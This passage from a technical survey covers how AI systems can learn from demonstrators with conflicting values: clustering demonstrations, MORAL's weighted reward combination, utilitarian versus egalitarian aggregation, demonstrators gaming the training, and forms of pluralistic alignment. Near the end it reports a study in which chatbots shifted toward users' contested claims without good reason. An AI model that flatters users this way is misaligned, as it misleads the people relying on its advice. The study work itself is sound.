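2. For every demonstration, calculate the probability that it came from each group.
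3. Refit each group's reward function, counting every demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

The researchers tested this method on 12 routes across a small grid with puddles, five from a walker who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed for five groups, and the method found two distinct policies and three duplicates. One of the second walker's routes was ambiguous, and the method gave it a 0.3 probability of coming from the first walker. In a driving simulator, one person imitated four kinds of driver, including one who deliberately hit every car. Treating all the driving as a single expert's gave worse results than grouping it.

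Babeş-Vroman and colleagues act for a new driver by averaging the groups' reward functions, weighting each by the probability that the driver belongs to that group. The average is a best guess about one person, not a compromise between people. As the driver provides more evidence, one of the weights should approach 1, whereas more evidence about the 100 people in the diagnosis example would only confirm that they disagree.

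Someone also has to choose the number of groups, unless the method infers it from the data, as the statistical model in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) does. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) shows how much a wrong number can hurt a leading method, using demonstrations of six different ways to push an object. On a scale where 1 means perfect grouping, the method scored 0.90 when set to find six groups, 0.74 when set to three and 0.62 when set to twelve.

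Mone and colleagues' own method sorts demonstrations by how the robot moves and only then infers reward functions. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and it scored 1.00 on the same task. On a reaching task, however, it found twelve groups where the researchers had built in six. It separated reaches made with the elbow up from those made with the elbow down, although the true reward depended only on the fingertip. Mone and colleagues see this as an advantage because an operator can choose between the two styles. It could be a problem for a developer who combines values by giving each group equal weight, because a goal that people pursue in two styles would count twice.

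A person's aims may also change partway through a demonstration. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows for this by assigning an intention to each step rather than to the whole demonstration.

Demonstrators who disagree may still share some prohibitions, and Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to infer these too in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They mixed ten unlabelled routes from a walker who loves grass with ten from one who loves rocks. The method correctly identified water as off limits to both, but it also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because neither walker had happened to step on them. With written advice, the same reasoning could rule out a promising compromise as unacceptable to everyone because nobody had thought of it.

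### How MORAL combines reward functions

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, present a complete method for learning from demonstrators who conflict. The name stands for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning. It requires labelled demonstrations and works as follows:

1. Infer one reward function from each demonstrator's data, using a form of IRL that also produces a policy imitating that demonstrator.
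2. Divide each reward function by the size of the total reward that its own imitating policy earns.
3. Start with a probability distribution over possible weights for the reward functions. No weight may be negative, and at first no combination is more likely than another.
4. Train a policy on the weighted sum of the reward functions, using the average of the weights under the current distribution.
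5. Show someone two of the policy's own runs and ask which is better.
6. Use the answer to update the distribution over weights, then return to step 4.

The update uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the two demonstrators' reward functions give run A scores of 3 and 1, and run B scores of 1 and 3. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, A totals 2.5 and B totals 1.5, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. With the weights reversed, the chance is 27%. If the two weightings start out equally likely and the person prefers A, the probability of the first weighting rises to 73%. A second such answer would raise it to 88%.

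The example also shows why step 2 matters. If all the scores were ten times as large, a single answer would raise the probability of the first possibility above 99.99%, so one careless answer could almost completely determine the weights.

MORAL asks fewer questions by choosing pairs of runs where either reply would rule out a lot. In practice, these are pairs where the two replies are about equally likely under the current distribution.

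The researchers tested the method in two grid worlds where a program answered the questions. In the first, an agent had 75 time steps to escort six lost people to safety and use a fire extinguisher. The researchers wrote the reward for using the extinguisher by hand, and IRL inferred the value of rescuing people from 50 simulated demonstrations. The program chose whichever run saved more people and broke ties by time at the extinguisher. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward function from comparisons alone asked 1,000 questions and saved 5.62 people, but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the handwritten reward, and its extra questions only roughly made up for them.

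In the second world, the demonstrators had conflicting priorities. An agent had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, which was not enough to do everything. One set of demonstrations concentrated on helping and the other on cleaning, and both avoided breaking vases. The researchers varied the program's target balance of delivering, helping and cleaning, and trained a separate policy for each balance. With 25 questions per policy, most policies came very close to the target.

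The researchers removed the delivery reward and had the program rate whichever run broke more vases as better, but the agent learned to break fewer. Both demonstrators' reward functions penalised breakages and the weights could not be negative, so no available combination favoured breaking vases. This protection requires every reward function in the mixture to share the norm against breaking vases. When the researchers included the handwritten delivery reward, which ignored vases, policies that gave deliveries more weight also tended to break more vases.

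MORAL is less reliable when the replies are inconsistent. Replacing a tenth of them with random ones noticeably worsened the match to the requested balance. Real people would probably reply less consistently than the program did.

Peschl and colleagues' method finds good compromises between the demonstrators, but they say that a single expert must decide which one the policy should aim for. As with CAIL's rankings, the result then depends on whose judgement the developer uses.

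### Why a weighted sum favours compromise

MORAL also rewards the policy for varied behaviour, which it measures by entropy. Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about the policy that results when the weights are fixed. Let p_i be the distribution of behaviour that maximum-entropy IRL attributes to demonstrator i, and let the weights w_i add up to 1. The policy that maximises the weighted reward plus entropy also minimises

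w₁ × KL(π ‖ p₁) + w₂ × KL(π ‖ p₂) + …

Under maximum-entropy IRL, log p_i equals demonstrator i's reward minus a constant, log Z_i. The divergence KL(π ‖ p_i) is the average of log π − log p_i over the policy's own behaviour, so it equals the average of log π minus demonstrator i's reward, plus log Z_i. The weighted sum of these divergences is therefore the average of log π minus the weighted reward, plus a constant. Entropy is minus the average of log π, so minimising this sum is equivalent to maximising weighted reward plus entropy.

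The theorem also implies that, for a single decision, the policy that minimises the weighted sum of divergences is proportional to the product p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …. Directly imitating the pooled data instead gives the average of the demonstrators' distributions. If one demonstrator favours Tell and another favours Withhold, but both would quite often choose Ask, the product can give Ask a higher probability than the average does.

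| | Tell | Ask | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstrator | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Second demonstrator | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Pooled policy | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Product policy, equal weights | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The last row is the square root of each column's product (about 0.118, 0.28 and 0.118) divided by the sum of the three roots. Ask is the least likely answer under the pooled policy and by far the most likely under the product.

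Direct imitation keeps both extremes because its divergence penalises a policy for giving too little probability to anything in the data. MORAL's divergences run in the opposite direction and penalise a policy for doing things a demonstrator would hardly ever do, so both extremes lose probability. The result still depends on the weights, and if the first demonstrator's weight is 0.75, the product policy gives Tell a probability of 47%, Ask 45% and Withhold 8%.

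This preference for compromise depends on knowing people's second choices, but the 100 written answers contain only first choices. If a developer took them literally, each writer would give a probability of 1 to their own answer and 0 to every other, so the product would be zero for every answer. IRL can infer second choices only from a person's other demonstrations or from assumptions about how values generalise.

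The product also gives every demonstrator something close to a veto. If the second demonstrator gave Ask a probability of 0.001 and moved the rest to Withhold, the product policy would choose Ask only 6% of the time, even though the first demonstrator's probability for Ask had not changed. This is reasonable if the objection is serious, but it also makes the result very sensitive to small errors in estimating very low probabilities.

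Combining reward functions also has an advantage over pooling demonstrations when it comes to efficiency. The proof about the fast and cautious drivers showed that pooled data can produce an inefficient policy, and *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) reports that this often happens when a policy imitates blends of two demonstrators' data. Leaving aside the entropy term, a policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of reward functions can't be inefficient as judged by those functions, because any policy that did better for one demonstrator and no worse for the others would have a higher total.

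### The sum or the worst-off

Once the developer has a reward function for each person, there are different ways to combine them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which studies systems that act for several people at once, mentions two common rules. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, and the egalitarian rule maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. Suppose IRL gave these scores for the diagnosis question.

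| | Tell | Ask | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 Tell writers | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 35 Withhold writers | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 Ask writers | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Worst-off group | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule selects Tell, which leaves 55 people with nothing. The egalitarian rule selects Ask, although 80 people get only a fifth of what their own answer would have given them. There is a serious moral argument for each choice, and the demonstrations don't show which is right.

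*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) describes a family of averages that runs from the ordinary average, through the geometric mean, to the minimum. The geometric mean multiplies everyone's rewards and takes a root, so it falls sharply when anyone gets very little. Ask has the highest geometric mean in the table, because Tell and Withhold each leave at least one group with zero.

It also matters whether fairness applies to every answer or to the average over many answers. A chatbot that chooses at random, recommending Tell and Withhold about 35% of the time each and Ask about 30%, gives all three groups an expected score of 0.41, twice what the worst-off group gets if the chatbot always recommends Ask. That might suit a service that people use every day. But a family that asks once about a dying relative gets only one answer, so a fair average across families does little for them.

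The egalitarian rule, applied strictly, lets a single person determine the outcome. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a milder version, the average reward of the worst-off 30% of users. It also uses the overall average and a measure based on the product of rewards. A method that first sorted users into groups with similar preferences did better on these measures than a single model fitted to everyone's pooled feedback. The methods in that study learned from feedback rather than demonstrations, but the results suggest that some of the conflict between these rules comes from using one reward function for everybody.

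The best-known argument for the sum is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises. Suppose each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and so do society's. Suppose also that society treats everyone symmetrically and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then society must rank prospects by the sum of people's utilities. A defender of the worst-off could reject the assumption that society should treat risk as a rational individual does, since a fair lottery may be better than giving one person the prize for certain. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to measure different people's utilities on one scale, which is needed for the sum to be meaningful.

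### Comparing one person's scores with another's

The choice of scale can change the outcome. If we multiply the Withhold writers' scores by 1.2, the averages become 0.45 for Tell, 0.37 for Ask and 0.48 for Withhold, so Withhold now has the highest sum, even though nobody's ranking has changed. The egalitarian rule also depends on where each person's zero lies. If we subtract 1 from all the Tell writers' scores, their preferences stay the same, but they become the worst-off under Ask and Withhold, and the rule selects Tell.

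IRL cannot put different people's rewards on a common scale. As with a preference model's scores, adding a constant to all of a person's rewards doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so demonstrations can't show where that person's zero should be. Multiplying the rewards does change the behaviour that maximum-entropy IRL predicts. A person who scores one answer 1 point above another should choose it 73% of the time, and a person with a 3-point gap should choose it 95% of the time. The size of the inferred rewards therefore measures how consistently a person chooses, not how much they care. When the rewards are summed, someone who cares deeply but wavers would have less influence than someone who cares little but always makes the same choice.

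Developers usually scale each person's rewards by convention. Fickinger and colleagues make each person's rewards add up to 1, and MORAL divides each reward function by what its own demonstrator's policy can earn. Such conventions are meant to give people a roughly equal say, which is reasonable, but they don't measure how much anything matters to anyone. The choice of convention can also change how much influence a person has. Suppose someone thinks Tell and Ask are equally good and Withhold is unacceptable. If rewards must add up to 1, that person gives Tell and Ask 0.5 each. If the best answer must score 1 and the worst 0, they give both 1, and so have twice as much influence in favour of Ask.

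MORAL partly avoids this difficulty by learning its weights from one person's comparisons between whole runs. In effect, that person decides how much one demonstrator's satisfaction is worth relative to another's.

### When demonstrators gain by misrepresenting their values

So far, everyone has demonstrated what they think is correct. But demonstrators who know that a system will combine their values may get a result closer to what they want by demonstrating something else. Suppose a robot learns to drive at the average of the speeds that two parents demonstrate. One parent drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the speed they think is correct. The other wants the robot to drive at 60, so they drive at 80, which makes the average 60.

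The same trick works on maximum-entropy IRL applied to pooled demonstrations. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) explain that this method chooses rewards so that the policy's average features match the demonstrators' average features. Features here are measured aspects of behaviour, such as speed or time spent in a certain place. With N demonstrators, a person who wants the average to equal their own ideal should aim for

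N × (own ideal) − (sum of the other people's features)

Demonstrators can't always reach that target, but they can get as close as the environment permits. A computer can find the best false demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect against lying. Finding that demonstration does require knowing what the others will demonstrate.

A demonstrator benefits from misrepresenting their values only in some cases. In the earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues simulated a person who valued two of three features in a small grid world. The person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other demonstrator valued one of those two features, but did better by distorting the demonstration when the other valued only the third.

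A better aggregation rule cannot remove the problem altogether. Both papers apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about voting and similar procedures. A procedure is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that, if people may have any preferences, a straightforward procedure must either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person choose among those available. A straightforward procedure that uses chance must be a lottery over procedures of those kinds. The theorem applies to demonstrations when people care about what the system will do later and little about the demonstration itself. It also assumes that the system can't charge people for their influence.

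In the diagnosis example, suppose the chatbot always gives the most common answer. If everyone writes honestly, Tell wins with 45 answers. The 20 Ask writers like Tell least, so they do better by writing Withhold, which then wins 55 to 45.

Direct imitation avoids this incentive to exaggerate on a single prompt if the chatbot draws its answer at random from the policy. Each of the 100 written answers then adds one percentage point to the chance of that answer, so everyone does best by writing their true favourite. In Gibbard's terms, this is a lottery in which each demonstrator has a 1% chance of choosing the outcome. But direct imitation doesn't search for a compromise, and methods that do give demonstrators a reason to exaggerate again. The product policy is clearly vulnerable, because a demonstrator can nearly eliminate a compromise by pretending that they would never accept it.

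Gibbard's theorem also applies to reputation rules like da Silva's. Such a rule may make manipulation harder, but it can't make honesty the best strategy for everyone in every case unless demonstrations matter to the people who give them.

### When a false demonstration has a cost

A parent who drives at 80 to influence a robot also has to sit in the car. Fickinger and colleagues build this into what each person wants to maximise:

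β × (reward from one's own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does later)

A large β means the demonstration itself matters a lot. Suppose people make a single choice and score the options in whole numbers from 0 to M. Anyone who demonstrates something other than a favourite option loses at least 1 point on the demonstration, which is a loss of at least β after weighting. They can gain at most M from the robot's later behaviour, so if β is greater than M, they never benefit from lying, whatever aggregation rule the developer uses.

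That condition is hard to meet. With scores from 0 to 10, the demonstration would have to matter more than ten times as much as the robot's behaviour, and even more if the gap between someone's best and second-best options is small. A smaller weight on the demonstration can still reduce manipulation. When three people vote among three options, with ties broken at random, a third of the possible preferences leave a voter open to manipulation if the vote has no direct consequences, but only a ninth do if the demonstration matters as much as the result. In the researchers' grid world, though, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β exceeded about 100.

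The condition is hardest to meet for systems that many people will use for a long time. A parent demonstrates a few trips, but the robot may then drive for years, so the demonstrations matter little compared with the driving that follows. Written answers are even worse, because someone who writes advice about a stranger's dying relative doesn't have to live with the consequences. Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks, with almost no consequences for themselves. The researchers suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where posting such remarks would have had consequences for them.

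It is unclear how often strategic demonstration happens in practice. The proofs assume that demonstrators understand the training method and can predict what others will do, and the experiments use simulated people on small grids. A contractor who writes answers for a wage has little reason to demonstrate strategically, but a campaign group or a company whose product the chatbot might recommend has much more.

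Even perfectly honest demonstrations don't show how much each person values the options they didn't choose, which a developer needs to know to combine their values. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with three options and two people. One person scores the options 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the largest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person would demonstrate it. A robot can find the best option for a single demonstrator by watching what they choose, but if it learns only the favourites of several demonstrators, it may keep choosing a worse option however long it watches.

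One proposed method draws out the rest of each person's ranking by letting people choose repeatedly. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before, which gives people a reason to work down their lists in order. An option earns 1 point for each person who chooses it first, half a point for each who chooses it second, a third of a point for each who chooses it third, and so on. The robot then picks an option at random, half the time with probability proportional to the points and half the time with every option equally likely. With M options, the best possible total reward is at most on the order of √(M log M) times the expected total.

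That guarantee is weak when there are only a few options. In the diagnosis example, Tell would earn 63.3 points and Ask and Withhold 60 each, so the chatbot would recommend each about a third of the time. This would make almost no use of the inferred rankings, in which 80 of the 100 demonstrators put Ask second.

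## Learning several targets instead of one

Most methods so far produce a single policy that treats every user alike, whether it always gives one answer or draws from a mixture. A developer can instead leave the conflict unresolved and train a policy that can express each side. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a policy to do this, and later researchers often use its terms.

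### Three forms of pluralism

Overton pluralism means covering all the reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Steerable pluralism means answering from a stated perspective, such as a value or a school of thought. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would.

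| Form | What the chatbot does when asked about the dying relative | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains Tell, Withhold and Ask in one answer, with reasons for each | Which views are reasonable |
| Steerable | Recommends Tell to a user who wants advice that puts the patient's right to know first, and Withhold to one who puts the family's duty to protect first | Which values users may select |
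| Distributional | Recommends Tell 45% of the time, Withhold 35% and Ask 20% | Whose answers to match |

These choices can matter as much as an aggregation rule. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Suppose the developer includes an answer only if at least a quarter of the demonstrators wrote it. Ask then drops out, although all 80 of the other demonstrators ranked it second. A lower threshold would admit Ask, but it might also give a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one.

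Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring both kinds of error using coverage, the share of people's views that an answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. If people hold three views, an answer that presents two of them, Tell and Ask, along with an invented fourth scores two thirds on each measure.

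A developer who wants Overton pluralism has to create demonstrations of it, perhaps by merging the existing answers. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined the outputs of several models that each represented a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives. This form of pluralism has received the least attention. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that stated both a form of pluralism and a human population to measure it against, and only four concerned Overton pluralism.

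Ordinary SFT on the 100 answers comes close to the distributional result, but only because of who the developer happened to recruit. To steer the model, the developer has to change the training data.

### Conditioning on the demonstrator or on a value

To make a policy steerable, the developer can add a condition, c, to each demonstration. It might identify the demonstrator or describe a value in words. The loss becomes

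loss = −Σ log π(y_i | x_i, c_i)

If Tell and Withhold answers come with different conditions, the policy no longer has to divide probability between them. Suppose the developer attaches "the family should decide" to all 35 Withhold answers and to five of the Ask answers. Under that condition, the best-fitting policy recommends Withhold 87.5% of the time and Ask 12.5%, regardless of the Tell answers. Unlike a code that identifies a person, which is useful only for people in the data, a description like this can also work for new users, because a language model has already learned something about what the words mean.

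Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested conditioning a model on the individual annotator. They used SFT to train a separate small set of added parameters on the labels and explanations of each of the four *VariErr NLI* annotators. They then trained further with DPO, preferring the target annotator's response over another annotator's response to the same item. Both responses had the same label, so this step mostly taught the model how the annotator reasons and writes. The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

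| Method | Matches the annotator's label | Recognisable in groups of outputs | Recognisable from one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 50 examples and a written profile | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
| SFT for each annotator | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% |

The third column gives the average probability that a classifier assigned to the right annotator after seeing many outputs together. For the last column, another language model compared one output with the four annotators' own responses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The policies had learned real differences between people, but these were hard to see in any one response. The differences also included habits such as writing at length or hedging, so a policy conditioned on a Withhold writer may copy that person's writing style as readily as their values.

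A shared model that received only an annotator's identifier distinguished the four people much less well than a model with separate parameters for each person. But training separate parameters for everyone takes a lot of compute when there are many demonstrators, and it doesn't help with a newcomer who has only a few examples.

A policy can also respond to a condition without representing it faithfully. Suppose 60% of a group would recommend Tell, while the unsteered policy recommends it 45% of the time and the policy steered to that group 95% of the time. Steering moved the policy in the right direction but overshot, so the gap grew from 15 points to 35. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing both the steered and unsteered policies with the group's actual answers. They also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, since a policy that relies on stereotypes will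 produce false differences there.

A model may need to match more than the demonstrators' answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that make decisions for organisations, reports that in one domain models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's own decision process. Such models may give different advice in an unusual case, just as demonstrators who recommend Tell for different reasons may.

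### Describing a group without asking it

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, steer a model with examples that no human has labelled. Given a group, such as Nigerians or US Republicans, their method works as follows:

1. Take a set of survey questions and assign the group random answers.
2. Use a pretrained model to calculate how predictable each answer is from all the others.
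3. Change answers one at a time, generally keeping changes that make the whole set more predictable. Early in the search, accept some changes that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck.
4. Put the finished set into a chat model's prompt as examples, then ask the model how the group would answer a new question.

With a 70-billion-parameter model, these inferred examples worked about as well as real survey answers. For countries, accuracy was 71.7% with inferred examples and 71.2% with real ones. The corresponding figures were 81.9% and 81.0% for US political affiliations, and 78.7% and 79.2% for people who prefer different styles of response. The researchers then made the inferred answers less coherent while keeping the same number correct. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both sets of survey questions, which is good evidence that coherence itself helps.

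Some countries did worse than the averages suggest. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil. A few human answers helped with the weakest cases. For Nigeria, adding four real answers to the questions on which the model was least certain raised accuracy by about 33 points, to 70%. With randomly chosen questions, accuracy reached only 42%.

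However, the survey tests counted a group's most common answer as correct. A model could do well on them without representing minority views, and might learn that a country "recommends Withhold" when 45% of its people disagree. Answers that are coherent according to a model may also be more consistent than people's actual views. There was no significant gain for political independents, whose views are harder to predict from their affiliation. Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that the method draws on patterns in pretraining text, which may poorly represent people with little internet access.

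### When nobody recorded who held which view

If the data contain neither names nor descriptions, the developer can have the policy find the types of demonstrator itself. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, adapted the two-network form of IRL that CAIL also uses. At the start of each run, their method draws a code at random, such as 0 or 1, and gives it to the policy. A third network, Q, tries to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and the policy earns an additional reward of

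log Q(code | behaviour)

With two equally likely codes, this reward averages about −0.69 if Q does no better than chance and approaches 0 if Q can identify the code from the behaviour. The reward therefore encourages the policy to behave differently under each code, while the network that compares the policy with the demonstrators keeps both behaviours realistic.

Li and colleagues tested this with 80 unlabelled demonstrations of overtaking in a driving simulator, some on the left and some on the right. The inferred code separated the two kinds correctly for 81.9% of the recorded actions, compared with 50% by chance and 90.8% for a network trained with the true labels. Without the code, the policy overtook on the right and then swerved left, apparently because it had been fitted to both kinds of demonstration.

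The developer has to choose the number of codes and their frequencies in advance. With only two codes, the three answers to the diagnosis question could not each have a separate code. The codes are also not guaranteed to correspond to values, and might instead separate long answers from short ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also infers a hidden trait of unlabelled demonstrators, in this case their expertise. If a developer applied that method to a value conflict, it might well classify one side as less skilled.

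Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, learn from comparisons between pairs of robot behaviours, without knowing who made each comparison. Their method, P3L, has four steps:

1. Train a network to represent each behaviour as a list of numbers.
2. For every comparison, subtract the rejected behaviour's numbers from the preferred one's. Then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the main directions in which these differences vary.
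3. Ask a new user to compare some pairs. Weight each direction, and its opposite, by how well it predicts the replies.
4. Add up the weighted directions to get a reward function for that user, and train a policy on it.

Step 3 weights each direction in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the user's replies. If one direction gave every reply a probability of 0.9 and its opposite gave every reply 0.1, the first would receive nine times the weight of the second.

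The researchers tested P3L in several simulations, including a kitchen where each user wanted the robot to do one particular task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. They also tested a version that was given the identity of the person who made each comparison.

| Number of possible tasks | Choices predicted, anonymous | Choices predicted, identities known | Task success, anonymous | Task success, identities known |
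|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4% | 100.0% | 33.4% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 84.1% | 24.3% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 72.2% | 78.4% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

A single reward function for everybody predicted only 50% to 55% of choices, so even the anonymous version had learned much about how users differ. But a reward function could predict choices well and still be too poor to train a policy. With four tasks, the anonymous version predicted nearly three quarters of choices, yet its policies almost never did what the user wanted. Results were better in a simpler reaching task, where policies scored 28.6 without identities, 31.7 with them and 16.7 with one shared reward function. Developers who want to steer a policy later should therefore record who gave each demonstration or comparison, even if only by pseudonym.

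### Training towards a measured distribution

For distributional pluralism, the developer can replace individual demonstrations with measured shares. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses the loss

loss = −Σ P(y | x) log π(y | x), summed over all questions x and answers y

where P(y | x) is the share of people who gave answer y. For the diagnosis question, this is the original loss on the 100 demonstrations divided by 100. The advantage is that P can come from a representative survey, so the shares no longer depend on who volunteered to write answers or how many each person wrote.

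Jo trained a model with a billion parameters on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys, keeping some back for testing. Jo measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability is on the wrong answers and how far it would have to move along the scale of options. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. Adjusting only the randomness of the original model's answers reduced it to 0.17. In a separate experiment, training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others, and training on politics especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

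Open-ended answers were harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something other than books that people read, the total variation distance between the model's answers and the survey's fell by only 0.07 on unseen questions, to 0.67. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. The model produced none of the survey's answers for about 30% of questions before training and about 20% afterwards.

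The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinion surveys did worse on a general knowledge test. The *Family Feud* model did better on that test, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and consistently told jokes without the punchline. A larger model might be less affected, but the experiments show that training for the right proportions can damage seemingly unrelated abilities.

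A good overall match can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups still predicts the correct total of 50%. If the groups were patients and relatives, such a model would attribute each group's view of disclosure to the other. A model with a small overall error can also omit a minority's answer. If people choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% has a total variation distance of only 0.1 from the true distribution, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

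### Telling users what they want to hear

A steerable chatbot gives a Tell supporter reasons to tell and a Withhold supporter reasons to withhold. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a system can therefore look pluralistic across its users while showing each of them only their own opinion.

They wrote 198 conversations in which a user makes a contested claim, asks for guidance, and then insists on the claim without new evidence or arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. Independent coders judged that there was a good reason for only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's. The models yielded most on interpersonal and professional questions, where there were few facts to check. The diagnosis question is of that kind.

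This evidence is limited because the study was small, both models are now old, and a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view was sometimes right. The researchers also didn't ask either model to adopt a perspective, so they measured a general tendency to give in rather than an effect of steering.

A defender of steering can reply that following a stated value is different from agreeing with the user. Suppose a user selects the patient's right to know and later says they would rather wait until after a family wedding. A faithful policy should point out that the chosen value counts against waiting. The developer could also have the chatbot name the perspective it is using and mention the strongest objection to it. This seems right, but it requires training that rewards the chatbot for holding its position, and someone has to judge which changes of position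 are justified. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that some judges would accept only published evidence as a reason to change, while others would also accept lived experience or an indigenous tradition.

### Values that may deserve no place

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that many common values are not worth reproducing. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and about 30% of adults consider physical punishment necessary. A chatbot that matched this distribution would recommend hitting children to a large share of the parents who asked. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the same problem and suggest excluding unreasonable answers before matching the rest.

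Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum standard. A system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They welcome pluralism in language and convention, and in trade-offs that respect those constraints, such as the one between individual freedom and family obligation.

It is unclear how this standard would apply to the diagnosis question. Kazeev and Phan would let a model draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. By the same reasoning, the chatbot could explain why a family might keep quiet but could not forge a letter from the hospital. Most Withhold answers would probably meet this standard, but none would be acceptable if the developer instead prohibited any help in keeping adults from learning about their own health.

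Kazeev and Phan answer the possible objection that the standard is itself a product of one culture by arguing that each part has an external test: accuracy is checked against the facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. By contrast, they say that one can only count how many people hold each attitude to gender roles or corruption.

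That reply works better for some cases than for others. Hitting one's own children is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a test of lawfulness would often allow the chatbot to recommend it. A test of competence might rule it out, because it harms children's development and mental health. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which outcome counts, and a parent may want immediate obedience. To exclude the advice, the developer has to decide that the child's welfare matters more than the parent's goal. Most developers would decide that without hesitation, and they should, but they can't derive that judgment from an external test. Kazeev and Phan sensibly recommend publishing the limits and the reasons for them, so that the people affected can challenge them.

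### Choices that people have to share

Steering is easiest to defend when the consequences fall on the person who chose the values. In the diagnosis example, they fall mainly on the parent, who didn't choose any. One sibling might ask for advice that puts the patient's rights first, and the other for advice that puts protection first. Both may get what they asked for, but their parent either learns the diagnosis or doesn't, and a sibling who tells cannot take it back. Similarly, passengers might choose how fast a car drives, but pedestrians share the risk.

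A chatbot that only advises has a fair defence, which is that human advisers face the same difficulty and that giving every family identical advice would not consult the patient either. This defence does not apply to a care robot whose patient asks it directly whether they are dying, because the robot has to do one thing, whatever the relatives have selected.

Wu and Bodhwani accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose one action. Sorensen and colleagues suggest doing this by choosing a "jury" of people to represent, estimating how each would score the possible answers, and combining the scores. As when combining reward functions, the developer must then choose an aggregation rule, and one person's scores are hard to compare with another's. Steering can still handle whatever affects only the user, such as how bluntly the chatbot speaks to each sibling.

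## Ranking or scoring demonstrations to train a preference model

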